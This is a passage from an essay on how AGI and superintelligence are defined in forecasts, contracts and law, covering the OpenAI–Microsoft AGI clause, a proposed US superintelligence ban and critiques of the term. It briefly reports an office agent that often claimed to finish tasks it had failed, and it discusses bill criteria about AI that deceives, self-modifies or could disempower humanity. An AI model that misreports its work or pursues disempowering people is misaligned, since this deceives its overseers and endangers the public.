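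Precise questions about the near future have a large advantage, because forecasters soon learn how wrong they were. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. No forecast of AGI has produced such clear feedback. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how well this skill carries over to less ordinary ones.

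Making a forecasting question precise often means asking about an event other than the one people care about. For example, one LEAP question described by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) is when self-driving cars will make up 20% of American ride-hailing trips. Anyone can check the answer, but it is little evidence of whether AI can do a lawyer's job. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey objects that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before machines can do every task or occupation. If so, someone preparing for that danger should forecast specific abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, and could reasonably ignore the date of AGI.

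Forecasters can recover some of the lost relevance by asking several precise questions about different parts of a broad idea. For AGI, these could include the share of freelance projects that AI completes acceptably, how much information about a job it retains after three months, and how much human checking its work needs. Forecasters could also state in advance which combination of answers they would count as AGI. Benaich could still do this for "AGI 2027".

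## Definitions in contracts and law, and proposals to drop the term

People can lose money or freedom when a contract or law leaves AGI undefined, whereas a forecast that leaves it undefined usually leads to nothing worse than an argument over who was right. For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when AGI arrived, and a bill now in the US Congress would send people to prison for building "superintelligence".

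### The Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows this condition through the companies' announcements.

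| Date | Who or what would settle that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No published test | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | The same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
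| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The only public definition in 2019, in OpenAI's Charter, was systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. The 2023 agreement was much more concrete: according to documents that The Information obtained, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

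This is an odd definition of intelligence. If several companies had equally capable AI, competition might push their profits so low that none of them would meet the definition of AGI. The figure also depended on what OpenAI had promised its investors, so more generous promises in its early years would have made AGI harder to achieve.

The profit threshold makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and the threshold ensured that it couldn't cut Microsoft off before its systems could generate enough profit to pay those returns in full. But the wording left room for dispute because it required the "ability" to generate the profits. A product earning $10 billion a year would take ten years to earn $100 billion, and the companies could have disagreed over whether it had that ability in its first year or only in its tenth.

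The parties also had opposite interests. Siegler describes the clause as a source of power for OpenAI, whose nonprofit board could originally declare AGI on its own. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel had to verify any declaration. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI, and access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. It would also keep rights to some models and technology after AGI.

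The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI for its own benefit, but the announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply. Independent experts could still have disagreed as widely as researchers surveyed about AGI. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but they again didn't publish the definition.

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, a verdict from the panel that came two years earlier could have saved OpenAI up to $20 billion.

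The companies replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. The change also settled a possible dispute over OpenAI's large deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted that it might challenge the deal.

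The new terms use two dates and a sum of money, which are easy to check. Greg Brockman therefore didn't affect the contract when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" four months later. Under the October 2025 terms, it would have mattered whether he was making a formal declaration.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise also depends on what AGI means. OpenAI made it because it was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It planned to work out the details case by case.

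The promise still appears to stand. Willison found in April 2026 that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions, and it kept releasing models that competed with those of Anthropic and Google throughout the autumn of 2026.

Whether OpenAI should already have stopped competing depends on how AGI is defined. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028, which would meet the promise's typical trigger of a better-than-even chance within two years. If Google DeepMind is the most likely to build it and counts as safety-conscious, OpenAI should arguably be helping Google already. But Minimal AGI is a much lower bar than the Charter's definition. The experts in the LEAP survey, whose definition is stricter than the Charter's, don't expect AGI to become more likely than not until the 2050s. By their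 forecast, OpenAI could keep competing for decades without breaking its promise.

If Brockman is right that OpenAI has probably built AGI already, no rival can come close to building it first, so the promise no longer applies. An untested claim by OpenAI's own president would then release the company from it.

The other conditions are just as open to interpretation. OpenAI decides which projects share its values, and the Charter doesn't explain what to do if two rivals are equally close to building AGI. No rival signed the Charter, so none can enforce it as a contract. The promise still has some value as a public standard, because journalists and employees can ask OpenAI why it hasn't applied the promise. They would have a stronger case if OpenAI named the measurements that would lead it to stop competing.

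### Three political meanings of superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement now has more than 71,000 signatories, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

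An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the call itself doesn't define the term. That description is close to Good's 1965 definition and just as ambiguous about whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. The ambiguity matters little for a petition, because people who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree that they don't want companies to race towards it.

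A criminal law needs more precision. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, count a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two conditions:

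- It has, or can easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The word "match" matters because most researchers call a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks AGI, and GPT-6 Astra already qualifies under the looser definitions. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) instead describe a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. That sounds more like superintelligence, but without a reference group it may still include current models, since they exceed the median adult at many specialist tasks. "Broad range" is also a much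 weaker requirement than the petition's "essentially all".

The disempowerment condition addresses the danger that the sponsors worry about, and a system could meet it without being good at everything. But nobody can test it directly, so regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a system breaks into simulated networks. "Undermining" a government could also mean much less than overthrowing it, so a program that only wrote effective propaganda might qualify.

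According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify their own functions. These characteristics are more specific, but not always easy to judge. In one analysis of office agents, for example, the agent often reported finishing tasks it had failed, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is deception or a mistake.

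These ambiguities matter because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The proposed department, with its board of scientific advisers, could clarify the definition through detailed rules, but it would have to choose the reference group and threshold that the summary leaves out. Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

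Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump gave "superintelligence" a third meaning. Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". Trump had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals set by people, so it includes spam filters.

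The table applies the three meanings to four imaginary systems. For the bill, it uses the sponsors' summary.

| System | Petition | Bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| AI equal to a typical adult at most mental tasks | No | Yes, if "human" means a typical adult | Yes |
| AI that can overthrow a government but is poor at most other things | No | Yes | Yes |
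| AI far better than everyone at essentially all mental tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The order has little direct legal effect. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and federal law covers the same technologies as before. That could change, because the order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports a 60-day deadline, which fell on 28 November. Wiley warns that federal terms may come to differ from those used in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

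Giella found both terms in use at several departments. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or was close to superintelligence.

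A statute banning superintelligence can define the term, so it would not also ban spam filters. The confusion is more likely to affect public debate. A voter who hears that the government is promoting Super Intelligence in schools and that a senator wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think the government and the senator disagree about the same thing. A pollster who asks about "superintelligence" can no longer be sure what respondents take the word to mean.

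### The case for dropping "AGI"

Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that it is time to stop using the term AGI. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings with no central one. This vagueness did little harm in the early 2000s, when AI systems did narrow tasks such as sorting post or detecting credit card fraud, because listeners understood that "AGI" meant something far more general.

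The best AI systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term no longer refers to anything specific. Because AI is much better at some tasks than others, it may meet one definition years before the next. Toner imagines three people who discuss AGI and think they agree, though one means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works like a brain.

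Toner thinks people mainly use "AGI" for two purposes. Some use it to say that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests they say that directly or use "superintelligence", a term that is also fuzzy but describes something still far away. Others use it to say that everything will change once AI reaches a certain point. She wants them to name that point and explain why it matters.

A reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing, and the executive order supports that claim. Toner's argument depends on a word staying useful as long as the thing it describes is distant, but a government can make the word's meaning less clear even then.

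The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that AI will not have sudden effects on the world when it reaches any particular level of ability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and changed military power at once. New AI has to pass through product development, adoption and changes in how organisations work, which can take decades. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives businesses and governments little guidance on what to do next.

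Events since then mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Prominent people declared AGI in September 2026, but no factory or ministry had to change its plans as a result. Slow adoption is a weaker obstacle inside an AI company, though, because the company can use a new model the day it finishes training. If that model greatly speeds up the development of the next one, passing a threshold inside one company could matter quickly. Their argument is therefore strong against AGI as a general milestone, but it doesn't rule out a narrower milestone for automated AI research.

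Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who are working towards different ends. In their view, it also makes choices about values, such as counting only paid work, look like technical questions, and it lets researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for, on the assumption that a general one will do everything. They want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue several kinds of goal at once and involve more people in choosing them.

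People could agree exactly on what AGI is and still think it a bad goal, so even a perfect definition would not answer this objection. The best reply is that general systems have turned out to be useful for specific goals. The same language models write software and prove theorems, and researchers pursuing each goal separately might not have found the method. This is a reason to build general tools, but it doesn't show that resemblance to a human is the right way to measure them.

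### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects the word "general". In December 2025 he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think it is general only because they can't conceive of the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He noted that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

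LeCun answered with a calculation. Suppose a task is to look at *n* yes-or-no signals and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of signals, and a rule must assign an answer to each, so the number of possible rules is:

R = 2^(2ⁿ)

With two signals there are four sets and 16 rules. LeCun took *n* to be one million, roughly the number of fibres in an optic nerve. He estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and allowed 32 bits to describe each. That makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a brain can be wired in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways and can follow at most that many rules.

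The number of possible rules is far greater. Just 52 signals are enough to exceed 3.2 × 10¹⁵, because 2⁵² is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. For a million signals, the share of rules that a brain could follow is practically zero.

The calculation is sound, but it applies equally to any computer that could be built, since all have finite memory. If "general" means able to follow almost any rule, nothing is general and the word is useless. Nearly all of those rules are random lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's meaning is more practical because it distinguishes a brain from a chess program.

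LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a computer can, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He is right about the inefficiency, since working out one word of a language model's output by hand would take 63,000 years. Their exchange gives a good reason to say "human-level" when that is what one means, but it doesn't settle which humans or which tasks the term refers to.

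### A vague destination

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the term. He argues that it can be vague and still refer to something real, and that the vagueness becomes apparent only as AI approaches that point. He compares this to driving from Rome to the Alps. The driver knows which way to go, although geographers could argue about where the mountains begin. That question starts to matter in the foothills, but even there nobody concludes that the Alps don't exist or that the driver has made no progress.

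Toner could accept nearly all of Irving's argument, since she also thinks the term worked well when AGI was far off. But she concludes that people need more precise words now that it is closer. Irving thinks quarrels over the definition are to be expected as AI gets close, so they don't show that the idea was always empty.

Irving's defence works best if the definitions describe stages of the same progress, from easier to harder. Some do. A system will match the median adult at most mental tasks before it matches the best expert at all of them. But other definitions set unrelated goals. A company could get much closer to earning $100 billion without getting any closer to a system that learns as efficiently as a child or rediscovers relativity. For goals like these, the term "AGI" is precise enough to begin work, but developers eventually need to specify which goal they mean.

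Debate over what AGI means is also poor evidence that AGI is near, since people have debated what justice means for thousands of years without any sign that a just society is near.

### Are the replacements clearer?

Toner proposes four milestones for people who expect a sudden change and gives a reason to care about each. Defining any of the four still requires some of the same choices as defining AGI.

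| Milestone | Why Toner thinks it matters | What somebody still has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | It could lead to an intelligence explosion | Whether people may still set goals and approve spending |
| AI as adaptable as people | It could cause massive, lasting job losses | Which skills, and how much practice |
| Self-sufficient AI | It could do without people | How long it has to last on its own |
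| AI that is conscious or has moral status | People should treat it very differently | Almost everything, since there is no accepted test |

Fully automated research is the most useful of these for an AI company. It has a clear reference group, the company's own staff, and a test that is easy to imagine: send the researchers home for six months and see whether progress slows. The difficulty is the word "fully". Suppose people do a share *f* of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly. If people can't work any faster, the most that research can speed up is:

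Maximum speed-up = 1 / f

If people still do 10% of the work, research can go ten times as fast, and if they do 2%, it can go 50 times as fast. A company could therefore be in an intelligence explosion when its research was only 98% automated, before it reached the milestone of full automation. The speed-up would be a better measure, and a company could report it long before then.

The milestone about adaptability is hardly a replacement for the term "AGI", since it is nearly the same as ARC Prize's definition. It leaves open the same questions about which skills count and whether to include a model's training in the comparison.

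Self-sufficiency has a sharper boundary. AI that needs people to mine copper, repair power lines or make chips isn't self-sufficient, however clever it is. A definition would have to require something like replacing every worn-out part indefinitely, because a data centre with a full fuel tank can run for days without anyone, and one with its own solar panels and a store of spare chips might last for years. Nobody would want to test this by letting AI try, and a government that waited for proof would get it too late to act.

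Consciousness is less clearly defined than AGI. Researchers can measure how well a system does a task, but they disagree about what would count as evidence that it feels anything. Consciousness belongs on Toner's list because it would matter morally, but using it in place of AGI would probably lead to more arguments over definitions.

Toner also suggests more vivid signs of radical change, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic statistics because some people who have studied the question think those statistics might not reflect huge changes. Energy is easy to measure, and the threshold is extreme. People now use about 20 terawatts, and after about four years of tenfold growth, output would exceed the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth. Such a milestone makes a prediction very clear, but it doesn't help a regulator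 decide whether to approve the next model.

The replacements are therefore clearer mainly because each is tied to a specific concern. Someone who knows that the concern is an intelligence explosion can work out that approval of spending hardly matters but speed does. The term "AGI" doesn't help in this way because people care about it for too many different reasons. Lawmakers can also write definitions around a specific concern. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a crude measure of danger, and better training methods make it cruder, but a company can check whether the rule will apply before it starts training.
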